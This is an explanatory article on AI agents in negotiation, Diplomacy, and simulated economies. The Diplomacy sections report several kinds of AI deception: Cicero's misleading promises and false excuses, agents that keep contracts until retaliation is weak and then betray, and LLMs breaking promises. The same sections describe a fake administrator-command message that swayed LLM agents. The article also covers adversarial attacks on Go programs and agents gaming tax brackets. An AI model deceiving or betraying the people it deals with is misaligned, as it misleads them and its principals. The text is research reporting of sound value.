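# AI Agents in Human Economies, Alliances and Organisations

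## What makes a market, an alliance or a company hard for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Most current agents combine a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools and a memory. Companies and researchers have begun to place such agents among people, where the agents trade, negotiate, form alliances and hold jobs. The settings include the board game Diplomacy, the online world EVE Online, office marketplaces, a small shop and simulated companies.

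An AI agent needs more than technical skill to do well in a market, an alliance or a company. Unlike the fixed tests that a piece of code must pass, a customer or an ally remembers earlier encounters, adjusts to them and may lie about what they will do next. Most of the vocabulary for describing this difficulty comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

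### Agents, harnesses and principals

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It acts through a harness, the software around the model that gives it observations, tools, memory and a way to act. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out and reports the result. The cycle then repeats. In a market, the harness determines whether the agent sees last week's prices, whether it keeps a record of who cheated it, and how much it may spend without human approval.

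A test score therefore measures a model and its harness together. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Safety results can change too. OpenAI reported that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the scope of a cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. That figure comes from a single evaluation by the developer, and most of the paper's evidence is about coding. Nobody has shown that the results of negotiating or trading agents vary as much between harnesses, though they probably vary somewhat.

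An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent runs a shop, the principal is the shop's owner, who bears the loss if a customer talks the agent into a discount. The principal usually sees only part of what happened. A poor result may come from bad bargaining, or from good bargaining for something the principal never wanted, and the principal may not be able to tell which from the accounts alone.

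### From Go to games with allies

AI researchers had many of their early successes in two-player games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A standard training method for these games is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself.

Self-play suits these games for a mathematical reason. Write u(s, t) for the average result of a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses strategy t. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's average result is −u(s, t). In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, some strategy s* satisfies u(s*, t) ≥ 0 for every t, so a player who uses s* does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Training pushes towards s* because each copy of the agent can exploit the other's weaknesses, and it settles only when neither copy can gain by changing strategy. An opponent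 who then plays differently gains nothing at the agent's expense, so the agent needs no knowledge of the person it is playing. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

Actual programs only approximate the safe strategy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attackers won by luring KataGo into blunders, even though they did not play Go well, and human experts could repeat the method without a computer.

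Outside two-player games of pure conflict, even the ideal guarantee no longer holds. Most of economic life consists of mixed-motive games, in which the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want a sale but disagree about the price. With three or more players, one player's mistake may enrich a second and ruin a third who did nothing to cause it. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) identifies special many-player games in which strategies from self-play still work with new partners, but this is not guaranteed in general. In two simple symmetric games examined in *Securing Equal Share* (2024), none of the self-play methods could consistently secure even an equal share in the worst case.

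Much of the difficulty comes from conventions. When players gain by coordinating, many ways of coordinating may work equally well, as long as everyone uses the same one. Language is the clearest example, since agents that invented their own through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied one self-play method to two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy, both without messages, which allows a direct comparison. Players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and one player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. The agent, DORA, beat top human players in the two-player version with an average score of 78%. In the seven-player version, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on data from human games, scored 11%,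 below the 14.3% expected if all players were equally strong, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When one copy of either version played against six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%, even though both versions had the same design and the same rules. So the trouble that self-play agents have with people cannot be due only to the oddities of human play. Each training run seems to produce its own habits. Later agents learned from human games as well as from self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Cicero, which negotiates with human players in ordinary language.

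### Dividing 100 points

A coalition is a group of participants who coordinate to gain more than they could separately. Suppose three players must divide 100 points, and any two of them can impose a division by majority vote. No division is stable, because some pair can always gain by voting for a different one. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to 200 points, and at least one pair holds no more than 66.7. That pair can vote itself all 100 points and split them so that both members gain.

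*Split a dollar game*, a blog post from 2020, describes a series of counter-offers among three players. They start with equal thirds, but A and B then agree to take 50 points each and leave C with nothing. C responds by offering B 75 points and keeping only 25. B has reason to accept, both because 75 is more than 50 and because C could make A the same offer instead. If B accepts, A is left with nothing and can start another round of offers.

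In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for its own members. Here it is empty. A calculation in *The Core* (Narahari, 2012), rescaled to a total of 100 points, shows that every player would need 50 points, or 150 in all, to leave no pair with a reason to defect. People can still reach a settlement when the core is empty. Narahari points out that a binding contract can hold a coalition together, and that without one, members may still refuse a better offer because they fear what the next round would bring. Swiss parties settled a similar contest by custom. In 1953 three parties with nearly equal votes held four, two and no seats in the government. The parties later adopted the "Magic Formula", a norm of sharing seats in proportion to votes, which changed their expectations even though the same coalitions were still possible.

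An agent among people has to discover those expectations, and cleverness can mislead it. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, gave three-person groups of students a prize to divide by majority, with up to three proposals in a known order. Say that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third, and that if every proposal fails they receive 20, 30 and 40 points. The reasoning runs backwards:

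- In the third round Carol needs one more vote. Alice's costs 20 points and Bob's 30, so Carol pays Alice 20, keeps 80 and leaves Bob with nothing.
- Bob foresees this in the second round. He offers Alice her 20, keeps 80 and leaves Carol with nothing.
- Carol, who can then expect nothing from a refusal, has no reason to vote against Alice in the first round, even if Alice claims all 100.

In the three-round games, the people who proposed first received less than half of the prize on average. Once the game became hard to work out, voters began to care about fairness and proposers moved towards equal shares. Given how people voted, offering one partner a near-equal share was close to the best a proposer could do, and an agent that followed the textbook answer would probably have lost the vote.

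Other experiments show that expectations can differ widely under similar rules. In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled data from majority-bargaining experiments through 2018 and found that the most common outcome was a coalition just large enough to win. Tremewan and Vanberg found the same in most games where three people could propose and vote at any time. But when Merkel and Vanberg had participants first earn the prize in a quiz, few tried to exclude anyone, and agreements fell between an equal split and one based on points earned. An agent that had learned to bargain from groups that usually form the smallest winning coalition would work poorly with these participants.

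Language models also favour deals that benefit a narrow majority. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to do the best for its own group. Every game with conflicting interests included one plan that would have helped all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and each left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

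### Haggling over a house

The bargaining range in a sale runs from the least the seller will accept to the most the buyer will pay. In an example Narahari takes from the founders of game theory, a seller values her house at 1 million rupees and a buyer values it at 2 million, so the range is 1 to 2 million. Any price within it leaves both better off, and the sale creates a surplus of 1 million for them to share. At 1.4 million, the seller gains 400,000 and the buyer gains 600,000.

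A second buyer with the same valuation can drive up the price. If the first offers 1.4 million, the second can offer 1.5 million and still gain, and the bidding can continue until the price reaches 2 million and the seller has the whole surplus. This assumes that the buyers compete, but rivals who meet repeatedly may learn to hold back. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level this way, without any explicit agreement.

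In practice neither side knows the other's limit. An agent that reveals the most its principal would pay gives away the surplus, and one that bluffs too hard loses the sale. Even an agent with full information may fail to reach a deal. In a second experiment, Ali used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, showed the proposer every payoff, and required a unanimous vote. In one game the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which gave the second group less than it would get without a deal. The second representative voted no, and the proposer's own group ended with 41. Another available plan would have given that group 57 and left the other two better off as well.

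Across 60 such games, only six ended in a deal that benefited everyone. The number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would help, but choosing among the four plans at random would have put a plan that benefited everyone to the vote about as often. The proposers failed at the simple social reasoning that a party with a veto will use it to block a plan that makes it worse off.

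### When the world does not reset

EVE Online is a persistent world, meaning an environment that is never reset, so wealth, debts and reputations carry over. Ordinary markets and companies are also persistent, unlike Go, where players start each new game on equal terms.

Reputation is what others expect of a participant because of its past conduct, so cheating can hurt an agent later. If an agent gains 20 points by breaking a deal but then loses 5 points of trade a week because its partner goes elsewhere, it is worse off from the fifth week on. A test that stops after the first week would record a success. An agent can also fail if its harness keeps no memory between sessions, because it can then neither honour an old promise nor recognise someone who broke one.

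People retaliate even within a single bargaining game. Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal failed, participants punished the proposer and those who had voted for it. Making a greedy offer, or voting for someone else's, can therefore lead to retaliation later in the game if the offer fails.

Wealth also accumulates, and sometimes buys power over later rounds. In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, Jordan (2001) analysed an extreme case in which votes are proportional to wealth and any coalition with more than half of the wealth can take everything. Three equal owners are not safe, because any two of them can dispossess the third. The only divisions that no coalition can overturn give everything to one player, or half each to two. Real economies have laws against such seizures, and Jordan finds that more equal divisions can last under a looser definition of stability. Still, early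 gains can change who can resist a coalition later.

People also adapt to an agent, so records of how they behaved before they met it may not predict how they will respond to it. If an agent learns that a seller drops prices on Fridays and buys only then, the seller will notice and the Friday discount will disappear. Researchers have measured this kind of adaptation in Go, though between programs rather than people. KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to its training, and the improved program no longer lost to the old attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used, and it won 92% of games against the improved program with a slight variant of the same trick (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

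### Who stands in for the people

Experiments on real customers or colleagues are slow and can do harm, so researchers often test agents with substitutes. Studies use four kinds of participant, and the choice affects which conclusions the results can support.

Recorded behaviour is real, but it does not change in response to an agent. In a replayed market, which is a test market built from recorded orders, an agent can buy a huge quantity without any trader raising a price. Such a test can show whether the agent reads a market well, but it shows very little about how the market would react to the agent.

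Simulated people do respond to an agent, but only within the limits set by their builders. Some are programs trained to imitate records of human behaviour, and others are language models instructed to play a customer or a manager. The imitations tend to perform worse than real people. Bakhtin and colleagues note that programs trained to copy human moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they copy, so an agent tested against them would look better than it is.

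Other AI agents can adapt, deceive and retaliate, and they are the right opponents for studying markets made up of AI agents. But they may share habits that no human has, especially when one model plays every role, as in Ali's experiments.

Study volunteers are the closest substitute for the people an agent would deal with in real use, although they may have less at stake than a shop's customers. Two studies tested agents with people in Overcooked, a cooking game in which partners must coordinate in a shared kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 users, run because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents played with other agents, with programs that imitated people, and with 73 people.

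An earlier Overcooked study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), tested agents with both simulated and live partners. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. With a program that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for such a partner. With live people, they also did worse than those agents, but by a smaller margin.

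## Diplomacy: negotiating alliances with human players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Players can also agree to a draw, and games with a time limit end with a score based on the centres each player holds.

Every turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. All seven players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment. The game uses no dice. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that in a clash each unit counts 1, each valid support adds 1, and the higher total wins. A French army that attacks a German army in Munich alone fails, because the totals are tied at 1. With support from a neighbouring Italian army, it wins by 2 to 1. But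 the rules don't force Italy to keep a promise of support. Italy may order its army elsewhere, or seize a French centre that the attack has left unguarded, and France learns of this only when the orders are revealed.

The powers start roughly equal, so a player needs allies to make progress. However, only one player can win outright, and every ally knows it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in the game, notes that players who coordinate against others have to hide it. Even so, good players lie sparingly. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Meta's agent Cicero, explaining that each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again.

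### How Cicero chose its moves

In 2022 Cicero became the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at human level using ordinary conversation. Agents trained only by self-play had habits that did not fit those of human allies, so Meta's researchers started from 125,261 games people had played on the website webDiplomacy. They used these games to train a model to predict what a person would do, given the position and the conversation so far.

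Imitation was not enough either. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a purely imitative model can learn false connections between what players write and what they do. Cicero therefore added a planning step, which started from the human model and shifted probability towards better moves. The rule is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would play move a, Q(a) is the value the player can expect from that move, and π(a) is the planner's revised probability. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. λ (lambda) sets how closely the plan follows human habits.

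Suppose people play one move, worth 1, 90% of the time and another, worth 2, 10% of the time, and λ is 0.5. The popular move gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(2), or about 6.65, and the better move gets 0.1 × exp(4), or about 5.46. Dividing each weight by their total gives the popular move a probability of about 55% and raises the better move's from 10% to about 45%. With λ at 5, the split would be about 88% to 12%, close to plain imitation. With λ at 0.1, the better move's probability would be more than 99.9%.

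The rule follows from assuming that each player tries to maximise value minus a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Since the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the planner applies the rule to all the players it is modelling, updates the values, repeats this, and averages over the rounds. The averages settle at an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, taking the penalty into account.

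Cicero used this mainly to predict other players' moves. For its own move, it chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to only 0.003. In the example above, the better move would then score about 1.99 and the popular one about 1.00, so Cicero would play the better move. It would still predict that a person in the same position would play that move 45% of the time.

Conversation changed Cicero's forecasts because τ depended on what the players had said. In one position from the paper, Cicero played France and proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead answered that it could not trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and left its armies on the coast. When England asked France to vacate Kiel and Holland in return, Cicero granted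 only part of the request because its planner calculated that giving up both would leave France too exposed. Cicero judged a promise partly by whether the other player would gain from breaking it, and had no separate lie detector for incoming messages.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero's messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by later standards, which Meta trained further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games. The researchers used a separate model to label each training message with its "intent", the moves that the sender and recipient seemed to have in mind. They trained this second model only on exchanges that looked truthful, so that its labels would match what a message said rather than any betrayal that followed.

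The language model learned from these pairs what people write when they have particular moves in mind. During play, the planner supplied the moves and the language model wrote a message to match them. Cicero's own moves were the orders it planned to give that turn. To choose the partner's moves, it considered orders that the partner was likely to give or would benefit from, and picked whichever was best for Cicero. It recomputed the plan every time it sent or received a message.

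Expert players rated messages in 126 positions. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. They rated only 37% of Cicero's messages as notably good by the standard of an average player, compared with 21% for the simpler model.

Several filters then removed bad messages. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test, and another check removed messages that contradicted the plan. Another filter, the most important one for the argument about honesty, estimated how everyone would react to a message and blocked it if the reaction would hurt Cicero. If Cicero was about to attack a neighbour, this filter would usually block an honest message to that neighbour.

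### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%; seven equal players would average 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

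Cicero's opponents were people who wanted to win, but the conditions helped it. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure kept Cicero's occasional muddled messages from revealing that it was an AI. The website warned users in general terms about AI research, but nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI. Cicero passed as human, except that one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

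### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics on a web page for the general public, and one of the developers said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and reached the opposite conclusion.

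In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero's plan with Germany came before its promise to England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

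Cicero's design helps to explain how its developers and its critics could both point to evidence. Its messages were tied to its planned moves only for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero took its intents from the model of human play, so a promise about next year was closer to an imitation of what people promise than to a commitment. Cicero could also make a new plan after each message, and what it had said earlier influenced that plan only slightly. A remark about a phone call doesn't concern moves, so it could not contradict a plan.

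According to Zijlstra, Cicero usually stopped writing to a player it planned to betray, because every honest message it could generate failed the check for strategic harm. After a move that had annoyed an ally it still planned to work with, it would often open the next round by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people who had used it after failing to reply. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. Zijlstra was recalling games from years earlier, but he had inside knowledge of the system, and his account closely fits the published design.

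Human players can misplace their trust in an agent even when it cannot send messages. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without messages, and in one game Zijlstra played Austria while it played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, then seemed to make amends by repeatedly supporting his units when this had no tactical use. He took these orders as an offer of friendship and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

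Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero by what it led people to accept, though it grants that Cicero's developers had aimed for honesty. By that standard, the false apology is deceptive even if no part of Cicero represented it as a lie. The developers' claim holds up better on the narrower question of whether Cicero's messages about its immediate orders matched those orders.

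### Persuasion or tactics

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, so their work doesn't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They used Meta's released code to run 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew they would face a bot. Before each negotiation they entered their planned moves, and they marked any lies they sent and any messages they received that they suspected were lies.

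An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.5% of people's messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. These rates are rough, since only about half of the flagged messages really broke a commitment, and the detector missed vaguer betrayals such as a false offer of alliance. Yet players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. They also lied to Cicero more often. About 5% of messages to Cicero were deliberate lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with about 2% of messages to other people (45 of roughly 2,280). So people may trust an agent less than its human rivals even if it breaks its word less often, at least when they know that one of the players is a machine.

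Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. Supply centres are a better measure of its advantage. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, while human players in the same role averaged 1.0. The averages were 6.9 and 1.1 for Turkey, but 4.1 and 3.9 for Italy.

Persuasion contributed little to this. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a success when a player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the player's original plan. Cicero and the human players made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. Attempts to persuade people succeeded 21.1% of the time when made by other people and 10.9% of the time when made by Cicero. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says Cicero was strong because it had seen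 a great deal of play and "knows what moves to make".

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games these three could use full language, in others they could send only messages about game actions, and in others they sent random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best form of communication added 0.2 compared with random messages, and the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

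But copies of Cicero already predict one another well, so they may have less to gain from talking than people do. Neither Meta nor Wongkamjan and colleagues tested a silent Cicero against people who could talk. Other players might think a player who never answers is hostile and ally against it, in which case even unpersuasive messages would help. There is good evidence that Cicero won mainly through tactics and that it persuaded people less well than they persuaded each other, but the evidence is weaker on whether it needed conversation to succeed in the league.

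### Agreements, breaches and sanctions

Reputation gives Diplomacy players a reason to keep their word, even though the rules do not. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested how strong that reason is among AI agents alone. They took agents that played without messages and let pairs of them agree on contracts for the next turn. One kind of contract barred each side from attacking the other, and another fixed every order that both sides would give. To choose a contract, an agent simulated what might happen with and without it and looked for a deal that balanced the two sides' gains.

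When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that signed contracts and broke them whenever they would benefit. The more sophisticated ones assumed that their partner would keep the contract and looked for the best response. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

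One defence was to stop negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract. A harsher one was to punish it for the rest of the game. The punisher chose moves to maximise V_i − αV_j, where V_i was its own estimated chance of winning, V_j was the offender's, and α was set to 1. If one move left the punisher with a 20% chance and the offender with 30%, and another left them with 17% and 15%, the punisher would pick the second because 17 − 15 is greater than 20 − 30. It would give up three percentage points of its own chance to take fifteen from the offender.

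When most of the players were punishers, agents that broke contracts at every opportunity won less often than the punishers did. The researchers next tuned an agent to keep every contract until the gain from a breach was high enough and the other players' power to retaliate was low enough. Against six punishers, the best version honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than they did. In games where it broke a contract, it waited until turn 82 or 93 on average, out of 101 or 110, and it won more than half of those games.

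Human players are familiar with this pattern of keeping agreements for years and then betraying an ally who can no longer retaliate. A tester who studied the agent's honest record up to turn 80 would have learned almost nothing about the coming breach. Sanctions are also fragile, because punishing also hurts the punisher and an agent that learns may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of punishers was nearly, but not fully, stable. No people took part, and fixed-format contracts leave less room than conversation does for excuses such as Cicero's claim that it missed a message.

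### Language models at the board

Cicero was a specialised system, and its language model is now old. Later work has used general language models to play Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) adapted one to the version without messages and had it play one power against six copies of an earlier agent. Across a pool of these agents, it won 22.3% of games, compared with the 14.3% expected if all players were equally strong. The pool included Cicero, but every agent in this comparison played without the search that had helped Cicero plan.

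Other developers skipped the training and let chatbots negotiate in plain English. One team reports on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page that it tried 18 models. The team writes that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These are impressions from watching games, but members of the team later published measurements.

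*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The software described the board in words, listed the legal moves and kept a private diary for each player. Players exchanged three rounds of messages per turn. The score added up years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. The best model, o3, averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, with margins of error of three to four points. The weakest in the table, Gemma-3-12B, averaged 29.4. In games without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew to 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that o3 held back from attacking players it had good relations with, though they did not test this directly.

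The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. GPT-4o judged whether a model had made a promise and kept it. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Models mostly kept promises to stay out of a fight, but broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit.

Duffy and colleagues read this as a sign that models break the promises that would limit them most. Mistakes probably explain part of it, because the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, support orders were especially prone to error, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The figures are also not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

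Instructions had a large effect on play. Under a prompt that called for constant attack, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Before the researchers revised the prompt, 59% of Mistral-Small's orders left its units standing still, compared with 24% under the most aggressive version. A model's apparent character in such a game therefore depends partly on how its prompt is written.

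In a separate experiment, every other power started out regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to change that. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lies and apologies won it over far more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as a compulsory order from an administrator worked about as often as the best ordinary methods, and it shifted allegiances more than twice as far. People would be unlikely to obey a fake system command in a board game, so this weakness applies to agents negotiating with other agents. The experiment used only one model as the target, and others may resist better.

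None of these chatbot tests included human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models with people, using a language model to label the tactics in their messages and then relating those tactics to success. Cicero is still the main source of results from live play against people. The chatbots that Duffy and colleagues tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models deceive more capably in at least one related game. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team tries to kill off the other players before they identify its leader. He watched the models coordinate elaborate bluffs and also expose them, but still found them limited at planning over a long game.

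## Simulated economies and colonies populated by AI agents

Cicero learned from a large record of human games, but few markets or organisations have a comparable record. Researchers have therefore built worlds in which every participant is artificial. They can run a small economy thousands of times, varying the tax or the mix of agents, though the agents may not behave as people would.

Earlier simulations relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Many recent ones use language models, which have already learned a good deal about human behaviour from text.

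### A tax planner that learns

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy of four agents. They gather wood and stone, trade them on an open market, and earn coins by building houses, each of which takes one unit of wood and one of stone. The least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. An agent's reward rises with its coins, but by less the richer it is, and falls with the work it does.

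Without taxes, the agents learned to specialise in roles that nobody had programmed. The two least skilled stopped building and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses.

The researchers then added a planner, another learning program, which set income taxes. Ten times per run it chose a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. The planner's goal was to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and

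equality = 1 − G · N / (N − 1)

where N is the number of agents and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. Suppose two agents hold 100 and 300 coins. G is 0.25, so equality is 0.5 and the planner scores 0.5 × 400 = 200. If a tax discourages some work but leaves the agents with 150 and 210 coins, equality rises to about 0.83 and the score to 300, even though the economy has produced 40 coins less.

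Training was unstable because the agents and the tax-setting planner kept adjusting to each other, so Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes and then slowly raised the highest rate the planner could set. The planner scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than with no taxes.

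The agents also learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes whenever rates fell at higher incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 10 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, but one that earns 20 in the first period and nothing in the second pays only 6. One good reason to run a simulation is to find such loopholes before real taxpayers do.

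Zheng and colleagues also tested an AI-designed tax schedule with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They removed trading because they could not design an interface that people found usable, and they cut the income thresholds to a third of their original values because people produced less than the AI agents. The AI-designed schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. On a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer participants, it scored higher than every alternative.

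The human participants faced one fixed schedule, whereas the planner that produced the 16% gain changed its rates from period to period, so the experiment did not test that gain. Among AI agents, the fixed schedule had also been only competitive with Saez's. People often blocked one another from resources or trapped each other in corners, which the AI agents had not learned to do.

Follow-up work stayed mostly in simulation. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, tried other simulated economies. In one layout, the planner beat Saez's formula by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse its tax policies for real use. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaced the planner with a language model, which also beat Saez's formula in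 a simulation.

### Large populations and unfamiliar partners

Neural MMO is a research platform modelled on massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which many players share one world. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) describes a world where 128 agents forage for food, fight, practise professions and trade. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) found in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* that agents trained in large populations explored more and learned a progression of skills. Competition is a likely reason, since agents have to look further away when the nearby food is gone.

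However, agents that train together can become too used to one another, even in a large population. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, measures how well agents perform alongside others they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into a "substrate", meaning the map and its rules, and a "background population" of agents trained separately. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background population until the test.

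In some tests the newcomers are a minority and have to fit in with existing conventions, while in others they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that makes self-driving cars and cannot know in advance whether its cars will be rare or common on the road.

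Across 21 games and about 85 tests, agents often scored well in training but poorly when they played with unfamiliar agents. Some "prosocial" agents trained with rewards shared among all players. In a version of the Stag Hunt, where cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky for anyone who tries it alone, some of these agents matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored close to random in the tests. They had only met cooperators in training, so other agents could easily exploit them.

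Prosocial training sometimes worked better than selfish training. In a game called Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river. Only prosocial agents learned to play this game significantly better than random. An agent among people would similarly need to cooperate while noticing when someone is taking advantage of it.

Leibo and colleagues also measured how well the background population did, since an agent can do well by making everyone around it worse off. Prosocial agents usually left that population better off. Melting Pot is still in use, and *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tests a new training method on three of its games.

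### Training with many kinds of partner

Each training run of a self-play agent such as DORA tends to produce different habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) use this variation in a method called fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with partners that have different habits. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns one habit and sticks to it. If half its partners keep left and half keep right, it has to watch what each partner does.

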